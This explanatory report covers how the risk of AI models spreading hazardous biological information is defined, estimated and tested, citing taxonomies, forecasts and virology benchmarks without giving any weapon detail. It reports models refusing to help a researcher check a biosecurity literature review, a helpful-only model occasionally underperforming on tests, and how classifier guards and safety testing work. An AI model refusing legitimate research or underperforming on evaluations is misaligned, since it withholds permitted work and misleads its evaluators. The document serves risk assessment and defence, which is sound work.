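# Hazardous Biological Information from Generative AI: How the Harm Is Defined, Assessed and Reduced

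## What it means for a model to disseminate hazardous information

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce text, images or other material on request. Developers train language models, which produce text, on very large collections of writing, much of it from the public web. These models can explain how a vaccine works or help a student with a laboratory report, but they might also give a person who wants to spread disease on purpose some of the information they need. That information could be about biological agents that already exist or, conceivably, ones that do not exist yet.

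Some researchers who catalogue the harms of AI classify the release of hazardous biological information as information dissemination. They trace the harm to the model's output, whoever receives it. Others classify it as malicious use and focus on what the recipient intends to do. The classification affects who should act to prevent the harm, and when.

### Information hazards

The concept of an information hazard predates language models. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information, or from the prospect of its spreading, where the information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom deliberately excluded false information. A leaflet that wrongly calls a dangerous drug safe can kill people, but that is a separate problem that needs a different remedy. Because the definition covers information that enables harm, information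 can be hazardous without hurting the person who reads it.

Bostrom sorted the hazards partly by the form in which the information travels. In a data hazard, the danger lies in specific details, such as the answer key to next week's exam. In an idea hazard, a general thought is enough because the recipient can work out the details alone. For example, a student who hears that the teacher reuses old exam papers doesn't need the answer key. Bostrom noted that merely showing something to be possible can have this effect. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to an idea or fact that is already public, as when a classmate mentions that the old papers are in the school library. Bostrom added that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire. *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book by Peter Wright, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

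Attention hazards weaken a common defence of language models, that everything they output is already on the internet. Bostrom argued that discussing published information can still be harmful, because an adversary has countless ways of doing harm to choose from and gains a good deal when someone narrows the search. People use language models to select and summarise information. The defence therefore works fairly well against the charge that a model revealed secret data, but much less well against the charge that it picked out the important information from a mass of unimportant material.

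Bostrom acknowledged that his typology lists ways knowledge can cause harm but does not estimate how often it does or how the harm compares with the benefits of knowing. These harms are not always bad. For example, information that lets the police arrest a criminal is a hazard only from the criminal's point of view.

### The dispute over publishing dual-use research

Biologists were having a similar argument long before generative AI. They call research dual-use when the same knowledge can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. In 2003, after the anthrax letters of 2001, a group of journal editors agreed that an editor might sometimes have to change or reject a paper because its possible harm outweighed its scientific value. The US government soon set up an advisory board on the subject. The board's hardest case came in 2011, when two research groups submitted papers on avian influenza to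 *Science* and *Nature*. In December the board advised the journals to print the general conclusions and leave out the details. Supporters of this advice feared misuse, while opponents argued that public health laboratories needed the full papers and that no workable system existed for sending the missing parts only to people who ought to have them. The board reversed its advice in 2012 after reviewing revised manuscripts, and both journals published the papers.

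The influenza dispute decided what would happen to two papers, but not the general question of when to disclose hazardous research. A decade after the typology appeared, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, still described the ethics of secrecy and disclosure in science as controversial and dependent on context, and noted that openness can also protect people. They recommended case-by-case decisions about publishing research data or results, but doubted that such control was possible for information that a language model leaks. The influenza dispute helps explain this doubt, because it involved two manuscripts with identifiable authors and editors who had months to argue, whereas a model generates its answer on request, without an editor reviewing it first.

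### How the category reached AI

"Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models", a 2021 paper by a group mostly at the AI company DeepMind, applied Bostrom's definition to language models. It sorted 21 risks into six areas, including information hazards, misinformation and malicious uses. Its examples of information hazards concerned privacy and secrets, such as a model giving out a stranger's address or revealing a security weakness after analysing many documents. The paper classed leaks of private data as an observed risk, and the leaking or inferring of other sensitive information as an anticipated risk, whose likelihood still had to be established. It discussed weapons under malicious uses, where the concern was computer code.

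Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models*, distinguished more sharply between information hazards and malicious uses. Information hazards can do damage "at the point of use" even when the user makes no mistake, whereas malicious uses arise from people who intend harm. They proposed addressing information hazards through technical changes to the model and care over its release, and malicious uses by limiting who gets access and monitoring how they use the model.

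A year later, the category explicitly included biology. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) merged earlier lists into a single taxonomy with an area called "Information & Safety Harms". This area includes the "dissemination of dangerous information", defined as leaking, generating or correctly inferring sensitive or hazardous information that might threaten security. The paper's example, credited to a 2023 publication by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is a model that generates information on how to create a novel biohazard. The example is marked as hypothetical, meaning that the risk is anticipated and not drawn from a real incident.

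The same table also lists help with weapon development under malicious use, so a request for help with a biological weapon fits two entries. This overlap is understandable, because the authors wanted a list for checking existing safety tests and did not claim that its categories were natural divisions of the subject. Other bodies have chosen a single category. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment of general-purpose AI, puts biological and chemical risks under malicious use, alongside crime and cyberattacks.

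The taxonomy's "hypothetical" label dates from October 2023 and is now partly out of date. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* recounts that several companies released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. Failing to rule out such help does not show that the models provide it. The finding also concerns biological weapons in general, so it does not change the status of the taxonomy's own example, a novel biological weapon.

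### Leaking, combining and inferring

The three verbs in the 2023 definition correspond roughly to three routes by which hazardous information can come out of a model.

The simplest way for a model to disseminate hazardous information is to repeat it from its training text. Models memorise some of this text, and larger models memorise more. They can reproduce it word for word, sometimes without being prompted to. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues reported an estimate that at least 0.1% of samples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, contained text copied verbatim from its training data, some of which included personal information. They also cited a result that indicates how much of a model's apparent knowledge is memorised. When researchers removed from a question-and-answer test every item that a model could answer by copying from its training set, the model's score fell from 44.7 to 22.0.

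A model can also combine facts that no single document brings together. Suppose one web page gives a family's street, another shows their holiday dates and a third mentions that the neighbour with the spare key has moved away. Each page is harmless alone, but a burglar could use all three to decide when to break in. Weidinger and colleagues did not define "generating" dangerous information, but the term can naturally be read to include combining facts in this way.

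Inference produces information that no source states. A model that infers applies a pattern it learned from many cases to a new one. For example, researchers already predict people's age or political leaning from the way they write online, even when those people have disclosed neither.

The routes may look identical to the person reading the answer, but they have different causes and so need different remedies, as Weidinger and colleagues stressed in the case of privacy. A developer can address repetition by removing the offending text before training. This may achieve little when the model infers the information, because the text was never in the training data. When the model combines information from several sources, those sources were in the data, but each may be something that nobody would want to delete.

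On all three routes, the harm comes from a correct answer, whereas misinformation is false and developers reduce it by making the model more accurate. In 2022, Weidinger and colleagues listed larger models, cited sources and document retrieval among the remedies for misinformation. Applied to hazardous information, each of these would tend to make the answer more dangerous. A model's mistakes about biology offer some accidental protection, which ordinary improvements in accuracy erode without anyone deciding to remove it.

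### One answer, three readers

Suppose three people ask a model the same question about a dangerous pathogen, in the same words, and a full answer would contain details useful for causing harm. One is a vaccine researcher, another is a student who has just watched a documentary, and the third wants to hurt people. The model gives all three the same answer.

If this is a dissemination harm, the hazard is the same in all three exchanges, because the model has produced the same hazardous text each time. The developer then has a duty to act before anyone types a prompt. The developer can keep certain material out of the training data, train the model to withhold the hazardous detail, or install a classifier guard, a separate model that reads requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as hazardous. Acting early matters even more with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download,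 run and alter, because the developer will not see the conversations and cannot take the model back.

If disseminating hazardous information is classed as malicious use, only the third exchange is a case of it. Responsibility then lies first with the hostile user and next with those who can notice that user: the company that runs the service, its investigators and eventually the police. They act during or after the conversation, often in response to a pattern across many conversations. The advantage of this approach is that the vaccine researcher gets an answer. Its weakness is that nothing in the exchange distinguishes the three people. Weidinger and colleagues observed that detecting harmful intent may require knowledge of the user that a company cannot obtain, or could obtain only by intruding on privacy. Developers have encountered the same difficulty in real use.

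Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, treats real help towards biological weapons as dissemination. It says Claude should not give such help even to a person who is probably doing vaccine research, because the risk of assisting an attacker by accident is too high. The reasoning rests on a thought experiment in which 1,000 different people send the same message. Since the model cannot tell them apart, its answer is in effect a policy towards all of them. If they ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, the model should explain what to keep apart, because most of them are curious or careful and the information is easy to find. Some other tasks are so dangerous that the model should decline even if only one asker in a million could use the answer to hurt others.

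A little algebra shows what drives the two verdicts. Let *p* be the share of askers who are hostile and *b* the benefit of the answer to each of the rest. Let *u* be the amount by which the answer raises a hostile asker's chance of success, and *H* the harm done if that person succeeds. Answering does more good than harm, on average, when

(1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *u* × *H*.

If only one asker in a million is hostile, an answer raises that person's chance of success by one percentage point, and the harm is a billion times as large as the benefit to one honest asker, then the right-hand side is about ten times the left and refusing is the better policy. If *u* is zero because the attacker would have found the same information in a library, refusing deprives the researcher and the student of a benefit and protects nobody. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows *u* or *H* with any precision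 for biological weapons. But the inequality shows that when *H* is enormous, intent, which enters through *p*, can matter very little, and the decision then depends almost entirely on *u*.

An old objection is that information harms no one until somebody acts on it. If someone uses a paragraph about a pathogen to hurt people, most views of responsibility place the blame on that person. Anthropic accepts a version of this, holding that a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. The objection also reveals an inconsistency in the taxonomies. Their examples of harm at the point of use are mostly disclosures that are harmful in themselves, such as giving someone a medical diagnosis without support or exposing private data to strangers. Biological information does harm only when someone acts on it. It is in the same category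 because Bostrom's definition includes information that enables harm, but the phrase about the point of use does not really fit it.

The objection is about blame, which is a separate question from prevention. Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk, and a risk can exist before anyone has done anything wrong. The locksmith comparison shows whether the locksmith or the burglar is more to blame, but not which of them could more easily have prevented the burglary. A developer can withhold an answer, but once somebody has read it, the developer cannot take it back and may never learn how it was used. Scale also matters, because a locksmith teaches a dozen people and can look them over, while a popular model answers millions under a single policy. These reasons seem enough to justify treating a small class of information as a dissemination problem, where misuse would be catastrophic and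 legitimate and malicious askers cannot be told apart. They do not justify treating biology in general that way. The objection also keeps some force as a demand for evidence, because if people can do very little with the information, there is not much harm to prevent.

### Uplift, baselines and what cannot be written down

Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Those resources, usually the open internet, are the baseline. If 30% of a group complete a task using the internet alone and 45% of a similar group complete it with a model as well, the uplift is 15 percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. The two measures can give very different impressions, since a rise from 1% to 2% is a doubling but only one percentage point.

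The uplift a model provides depends on who is using it. An expert (a trained specialist) may gain little because the model repeats what the expert already knows, or may gain a lot because only an expert can recognise the useful part of the answer. A novice, with little or no laboratory experience, has more to learn but is less able to spot mistakes. Studies define the two groups differently, so their results are not always comparable. Uplift depends just as much on the baseline. It appears larger when a model is compared with a search engine alone than with a good library or last year's model. Comparisons with other AI systems also raise the question of whether to measure marginal risk, which is the risk one developer adds to what others already pose, or absolute risk, which is the risk if every developer acted the same way. A company can show that its own model adds very little marginal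 risk even if the industry as a whole adds a lot.

Some laboratory work requires what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to explain. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser, and found that none had succeeded from published descriptions alone. Those that got one working had been in personal contact with people who already had. If making biological weapons depends on this sort of skill, a model that writes flawless explanations may still give a novice little practical help. Experiments are needed to determine how far it does, and how far a model that answers questions during the work can replace an experienced colleague. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the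 report describes substantial uncertainty about how much AI models' abilities raise real-world risk, given the practical barriers to producing such weapons.

The baseline also explains why risk assessors separate known threats from novel ones. A known threat, which some documents call "non-novel", is a biological agent or weapon that already exists or that somebody has described. A novel threat is deliberately made different from anything known, and possibly worse. Relevant text about a known threat may already exist, so a model could repeat or combine it, and comparing the model's output with the open internet makes sense. No such text exists for a novel threat, so the model would have to contribute by inference or by helping a capable person to think, and an evaluator has no reference answer to check the result against. Good performance on known threats is therefore weak evidence about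 novel ones, and company rules commonly set separate thresholds for the two.

### Three layers of evaluation

A claim that a model "can help with biological weapons" might rest on a written test, an experiment with volunteers or a guess about the world, and these support different conclusions. In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues proposed sorting safety evaluations into layers by what they examine.

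The capability layer covers the AI system alone, including its outputs, training data and filters. In biology, evaluators mostly test this layer by asking a model questions and having specialists or a program grade the answers. They often use a helpful-only model, a version with its refusals removed, because they want to know what the system can output and not only what it normally does output. Such tests are fairly cheap and easy to repeat, but they cannot measure uplift because they do not involve a user.

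At the human interaction layer, evaluators study people using the system. Measuring uplift requires comparing how groups with and without a model do on the same task. The systemic impact layer concerns the wider world, which for biological threats would include whether more people attempt attacks and whether public health services and the police keep up. Evidence is hardest to get at this layer because attacks are rare and a single one would be a disaster. The paper suggested that forecasts and comparisons with similar technologies could give a first indication before real effects are known. Records of how people actually use a model also help, and fall somewhere between the two layers.

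Weidinger and colleagues illustrated the scheme with misinformation. A test can show that a model makes false statements, but whether those statements deceive anybody depends on who reads them and in what setting, and whether public trust suffers depends on institutions such as the press. The same applies in biology. A model might outscore specialists on a written test and still give novices no measurable help at a laboratory bench. Help at the bench might also not lead to more attacks, if few people want to carry one out or if other obstacles stop them. Evaluators can work on all the layers at once, and the layers sometimes overlap. For example, an expert who attacks a model's safeguards is testing its capabilities, but the effort required also indicates how hard a malicious user would find it.

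Timing complicates the choice among evaluation layers. Weidinger and colleagues cite Collingridge's dilemma, which is that early assessments of a technology have the most influence over it but are the least accurate. Systemic evidence about biological weapons would come only after an attack, so decisions about releasing models have to rely on the other layers. Weidinger and colleagues also surveyed the evaluations that existed in October 2023. They found that most of those for social and ethical harms were at the capability layer, and that information and safety harms were among the least tested areas.

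## Risk estimates and expert forecasts

To turn a test result into an estimate of harm before any attack has happened, risk assessors adapt a method that engineers developed for equipment failures. In its simplest form it multiplies three quantities:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm if it does.

"Expected" has its statistical meaning here. It is an average over many possible years, in most of which nothing happens.

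AI could change all three terms. Uplift, the *u* in the earlier inequality, raises the chance of success. People who expect to succeed may also be more willing to try, which would raise the number of attempts, and help with a novel threat could raise the harm. Safeguards act on the same terms. A classifier guard lowers the chance of success by withholding help, and companies that sell synthetic genetic material lower it by screening customers and orders. Police can reduce the number of attempts by stopping people beforehand, and vaccines and hospitals reduce the harm from any outbreak, natural or deliberate.

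In a hypothetical example, someone attempts an attack once every two years, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success kills 100,000 people. Expected harm is then 0.5 × 0.01 × 100,000, or 500 deaths a year. But an attack would succeed only about once every 200 years, killing 100,000 people, and the remaining years would have no deaths.

If an AI model changes only the chance of success, raising it from 1% to 5%, expected harm rises from 500 to 2,500 deaths a year. If a safeguard then stops nine in ten attackers from getting the model's help, the average chance falls to 1.4% and expected harm to 700 deaths a year, so the safeguard prevents 1,800 of the 2,000 extra deaths. But the original 1% was a guess. If the true figure could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, expected harm without AI could be anywhere from 50 to 5,000 deaths a year, a range wider than the 2,000 deaths the model adds.

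### A calculation for lone attackers

Righetti (2025) carried out this exercise in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation. The paper covers only cases in which an individual or a very small group deliberately starts an epidemic. It leaves out states, larger organisations and attacks using agents that do not spread from person to person.

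Righetti split the formula into six inputs: the number of people with a given level of training and enough money, the share of them who could do the laboratory work, the share whom the police or other obstacles would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. The evidence came from case studies of past bioterrorism, comparisons with rare events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with specialists. Each input had a range instead of a single value. A Monte Carlo simulation drew values at random from those ranges 100,000 times to produce a range for the answer as well.

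Righetti's central estimate for a world without further AI progress was a 0.15% chance per year of such an epidemic, or 2,000 expected deaths a year. Righetti then supposed that, in a controlled trial, the share of science graduates who could complete a demanding piece of virus work was ten percentage points higher with AI, and that a panel of judges rated AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. With no new safeguards, the annual chance rose to about 1% and expected deaths to 14,000 a year. Righetti valued the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion a year. In a further scenario, where AI or other tools also helped to discover new viruses, expected deaths reached about 50,000 a year, mostly because Righetti assumed that the resulting epidemics would be deadlier.

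The ranges around these figures are very wide. Righetti's 90% range for the annual chance is 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI advance and 0.15% to 13% with it, so the top of the first range is above the central estimate of the second. The sevenfold increase is more reliable than either level because the first AI scenario uses the same chance that an attack takes off and the same number of deaths as the baseline, so errors in those two inputs cancel out.

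The increase depends on Righetti's assumption, which no laboratory trial could supply, that twice as many people without specialist training would try if AI made success more likely. Raising only the share of science graduates who could do the laboratory work to 10% left expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising only their willingness to try to one person in a million each year left expected deaths below 33,000. Raising both pushed the figure above 100,000.

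Six subject specialists and five superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting competitions) reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. Their combined median rose from 0.1% to 0.6% for the annual chance of an epidemic and from 2,000 to 8,000 for expected deaths, fairly close to Righetti's figures. The reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's estimates and reasoning before they answered, so their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be. The six specialists' median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000, although their median for the chance of an epidemic tripled. Medians of separate answers need not be consistent with each other, and one or two people can shift the median in a group of six. For some inputs, individual reviewers gave 90% ranges that did not overlap.

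Righetti considered the evidence strongest on how many people have the relevant training and how severe epidemics are, and weakest on how many people would want to cause an epidemic and whether what they made would work. The paper concluded that risks of this size call for targeted safeguards, weighed against other public health priorities such as preventing natural pandemics.

### Anthropic's two risk models

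Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) treats known and novel threats as separate problems with different attackers. In the known-threat model, people with few resources use AI to obtain a known chemical or biological weapon. Some such people already attempt mass murder by other means, and Anthropic's concern is that AI could give a novice the abilities of an expert and so multiply the casualties. Anthropic gives priority to biological agents with pandemic potential, partly because defences against them are hard to build and an attack might come without warning. The company cites Righetti's paper for its claim that AI could materially raise the likelihood of attacks, so the two are not independent assessments.

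The second model concerns moderately resourced groups, such as a team with expert backing, that develop a novel weapon. The damage could go far beyond that of COVID-19. AI would act more like a team of world-class specialists, suggesting hypotheses and improving designs, than like a tutor. For harm to occur, a well-resourced group would have to attempt this in breach of international agreements, succeed, and then use the weapon or let it escape. Anthropic considers each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely. If, for illustration, each step had a 10% chance, all three would happen one time in a thousand. Even that chance could matter because the possible harm is so large, but nobody has past cases from which to estimate any of the three probabilities, and Anthropic calls the model "inherently uncertain".

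In its safeguards against the first kind of attacker, Anthropic assumes that a project to make a known biological weapon would take months, during which a non-expert would need dozens of answers spread over weeks or longer. If so, a brief lapse in the safeguards would do limited damage, because the attacker would lose the help long before finishing the project. The company therefore concentrates on failures that would repeatedly give someone detailed and accurate help.

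If the assumption that a novice needs months of help is wrong, a novice could get a complete plan in one sitting and carry it out alone. An hour's lapse in the safeguards might then be as bad as a month's. Anthropic says it has no confident view on this. It says its classifier guards also try to block short requests, but that it would have less confidence in its protection if short exchanges gave real uplift. The assumption depends heavily on tacit knowledge, because a novice needs an adviser for months only if the work keeps going wrong in ways that a written plan did not foresee. Evidence that practical skill matters little would therefore both raise the estimated risk and weaken the case for these safeguards.

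### What experts and forecasters predict

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the probability that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. Participants then revised their estimates on the assumption that language models had reached particular levels of ability. Twenty-seven of the experts had a background in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey.

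The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written test of troubleshooting experiments, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to produce a living virus. With safeguards, the second estimate fell to 0.4%. The safeguards were a requirement that developers keep the leading models closed and stop users from bypassing their protections, and a law requiring sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers on how the AI abilities would change the risk. The 0.4% forecast assumes that these measures are in place and does not account for how likely governments are to adopt them. The first safeguard would also fail if a single major developer released its model's weights.

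Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The answers do not directly support 1.5% as the experts' current estimate for the real world. Anyone who imagines AI passing a difficult test years early is also imagining faster AI progress than they expected, and may raise their estimate for that reason too, so the figure does not isolate the effect of AI matching the virologists.

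A later survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, gives another reason for caution. It covered 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. By then AI had matched the virologists on the written test, yet the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%. The definition was, if anything, broader, since it counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage as well as those that killed 100,000 people. The panels differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that these forecasters gave the test result less weight after it happened than the earlier panel gave it as a hypothetical.

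The median also doesn't show how widely the panel disagreed. A quarter of the experts put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, a difference of at least 200 times. Someone using the formula to decide how much to spend on safeguards would reach opposite conclusions depending on which group's estimates they used.

Parry and colleagues repeated the survey after participants had learned the results of a controlled laboratory trial, in which novices with AI did no better than novices with the internet alone. The median forecaster had expected AI to help substantially. Superforecasters came closest to the true result and virologists were furthest from it, though the groups were small. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a future trial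 in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the panel gave a median of 0.7%, roughly double the initial 0.3%. The estimate may have risen less than fivefold partly because the question also counted accidental releases, which need not become more common when novices become more capable.

These numbers are close to Righetti's but not fully independent of them. Righetti helped write the 2025 survey, used its results for several inputs to the GovAI calculation, and recruited the five superforecasters who reviewed the paper from among the survey's strongest respondents.

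### Official warnings in 2026

Governments have tended to describe the danger without putting a probability on it. In an annual speech on 13 October 2026, Ken McCallum, the director general of the British security service MI5, named terrorists developing biological weapons, or even the creation of new pathogens, as the greatest concern about the misuse of AI, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). McCallum added that this potential had not yet been realised, but worried that "comparatively low sophistication actors" might gain new capabilities if governments failed to limit the technology effectively, as CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) reported.

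A security service may know more than any academic about how many people want to carry out an attack, which is one of the inputs Righetti found hardest to estimate. Reuters also reported that MI5 had caught potential attackers using AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods. This is evidence that potential attackers use AI, but not that they have used it for biology. Neither report of the speech includes an estimate of likelihood, so the speech is best read as a judgement about what deserves attention.

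MI5 has set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which draws on the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. According to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026), the institute reported in December 2025 that leading models had exceeded its expert benchmark on open-ended biology questions. The institute cautioned that results from controlled tests may not carry over to real work.

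### Is information what holds attackers back?

Sceptics doubt that better answers from a model would change the number of attacks much. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel, Casper and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research then available on topics including access to information and planning through language models. They argued that saying with confidence whether AI increases the risk requires both a sound account of how it would do so and a robust method for testing that account. It is reasonable to ask the same of every estimate above, since the estimates explain in some detail how AI would increase the risk but have had few direct tests.

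One sceptical argument is based on the historical record. Terrorist attacks with biological agents killed nine people between 1970 and 2019, according to figures that Righetti cites, five of them in the 2001 letter attacks. This is good evidence that successful large attacks are not common, but it does not show which of the rates now in dispute is right. If the chance of a deliberate epidemic were 0.15% a year, the probability of 50 years without one would be about 93%. At 1% a year, it would still be about 60%. The absence of an epidemic would be surprising only at a rate of around 5% a year, where the probability falls to 8%. Almost all of the record also predates capable AI models.

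The other argument is about what limits attackers. A successful attack needs information, practical skill and materials, and improving one of them helps little if the others are missing. Suppose an attacker would find adequate information 80% of the time without AI. Perfect information from AI could then raise the overall chance of success by at most a quarter. If the attacker would find it only 10% of the time, AI could raise the chance up to tenfold. Sceptics in effect hold that the first case is closer to the truth.

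This argument is much stronger than the one from history, but it rests on the assumption that a model only provides information. A model that answers questions during the work might also make up for missing skill. Anthropic believes that AI could lower barriers of skill as well as knowledge, but acknowledges that experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters. The same point applies less easily to materials, because a conversation cannot supply them.

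Those who take the risk seriously usually answer that rare, very large events account for most of the expected harm. In Righetti's example, adding half a percentage point to the annual chance of an outbreak that kills 300,000 people adds 1,500 expected deaths a year. To cause even 1,000 deaths a year through smaller attacks, terrorists would have to carry out more than ten that each killed over 100 people, which is far beyond anything on record. A history of small attacks is therefore weak evidence of where most of the expected harm lies.

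The reply also has a weakness, because the total can depend on events so extreme that nobody knows how to weigh them. Most of the sources Righetti consulted implied an average of between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowered the range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Forecasters, especially subject specialists, also thought that humans were much less likely to cause an epidemic of that size than the historical record of epidemics would suggest.

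Even with the larger figures, the reply answers only part of the sceptics' case, because it shows that a small increase in the chance of success would matter but not that AI causes one. Even if the danger from epidemics is very great, a particular model could add nothing to it if the people who want to start an epidemic lack the skill or materials and the model cannot make up for what they lack.

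## Tests of a model on its own

Whether a model could make up for what an attacker lacks depends partly on what the model can do. Testers assess this by giving the model written questions, setting it a longer task to complete as an agent (a model that uses software tools and works through many steps unaided), or having specialists question it for hours. These tests cannot measure uplift, but they supply much of the public evidence about AI and biological weapons.

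### Harmless substitutes and models without refusals

Testers use proxy tasks, which call for skills similar to those needed to design a weapon but are less dangerous. Asking a model to design a weapon and then checking whether it works would create the danger they are trying to assess. For example, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), probably the best-known question set in the field, covers laboratory methods that have both beneficial and harmful uses. SecureBio, which helped to write it, left out overtly hazardous material. The drawback of proxies is that someone has to judge how well skill at them carries over to designing a weapon. Anthropic gives this as one reason it finds it hard to estimate from strong test results how much a model would help an attacker over several months.

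Refusals also distort the results. On another SecureBio test, about pathogens of particular concern, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions. If testers count refusals as wrong answers, the model appears to know little. If they leave refusals out, the score rests on the small and possibly unrepresentative set of questions it answered. Ordinary models can also refuse to discuss research on the subject. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) describes trying to check the facts in a literature review with a group of AI agents and giving up after nearly every model refused.

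Testers therefore prefer helpful-only models. When SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI had switched off the filters around the model, but the model still refused many requests. SecureBio's specialists had trouble finding the limits of its knowledge in the areas of virology that two of them knew best. Two months later, for the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio also had a version of the newer model without learned refusals. In September 2026, however, Anthropic found that a helpful-only version of its Claude Mythos 5.1 still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks, though the company did not think this changed its conclusions.

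### Question sets

SecureBio wrote the VCT with the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Its 322 questions, many with images, are about practical problems such as working out why an experiment failed. The authors tried to write questions whose answers people could not find on the internet. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reports a human baseline of 22.1%, the average score of expert virologists who had internet access and answered questions from their own sub-areas.

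That score seems very low for experts working in their own field, but the marking probably explains much of it. Each question has several possible answers, and the person or model must select all the correct ones and no others. Suppose a question has five possible answers and an expert judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the rest. The expert would get the whole question right only about 22% of the time (0.74⁵). A model that judges each answer correctly 88% of the time would score about 53%, more than twice the expert's score, although the two differ by only 14 percentage points on any single answer. An advantage of all-or-nothing marking is that guessing rarely succeeds. With five possible answers there are 31 ways to select at least one, so a random guess is right about 3% of the time, compared with 20% on an ordinary question with five options.

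FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for biology, wrote LAB-Bench to find out whether models make useful research assistants, rather than to measure danger. Its multiple-choice questions cover tasks such as reading figures and understanding laboratory protocols. FutureHouse wrote one part by putting errors into published protocols for the model to spot. Ho and Berg doubted that this reveals much about misuse, since an attacker could look up the correct protocol. They considered the VCT much more informative because it targets practical knowledge that is hard to find in print.

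The UK AI Security Institute keeps its questions private. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, used more than 280 open-ended questions in biology and a similar number in chemistry. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology set. Models first beat them in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best model scored roughly 61%, about 60% higher than the experts in relative terms. The Institute describes this as "well beyond PhD-level expertise", though the model still lost almost two-fifths of the marks. On the questions about troubleshooting experiments, every leading model the Institute tested outscored the experts, the best by almost 90%.

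*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) compared 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025, running each ten times on eight sets of questions. The top score on the text-only part of the VCT rose more than fourfold over the period, and OpenAI's o3 did twice as well as expert virologists. Several models also matched or beat experts on other difficult sets, including one part of LAB-Bench. Prompting a model to reason step by step made little difference, but the extended reasoning built into some newer models usually helped. Developers have since replaced all the leading models in the comparison, but it still shows how quickly models overtook the experts.

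Scores on the full VCT have continued to rise, though more slowly:

| Model | Date | Tested by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists | – | Authors of the test | 22.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Early 2025 | Anthropic | 39.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Anthropic | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | April 2026 | SecureBio | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | SecureBio | about 54% |
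| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Anthropic | 58% |

GPT-5.5 scored higher than any expert who had taken the test. SecureBio notes that experts often answer only some of the questions, so it was comparing the model with people who had each seen a different selection.

Small differences in the table mean little. In September 2026 Anthropic reported scores from both the old and updated versions of its testing software. Claude Mythos 5 scored 56% with the old version and 59% with the new one, while Claude Opus 5 scored 59% with the old and 55% with the new, so the order of the two models reversed. Anthropic did not consider the differences meaningful. Scores on the text-only questions should also be kept separate from scores on the full test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model released in November, gives an expert score of 21.1% for the text-only questions and warns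 against reading its results on them as scores on the full test.

Later releases seem to have produced similar results. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, that model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 on the company's chemical and biological tests. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November.

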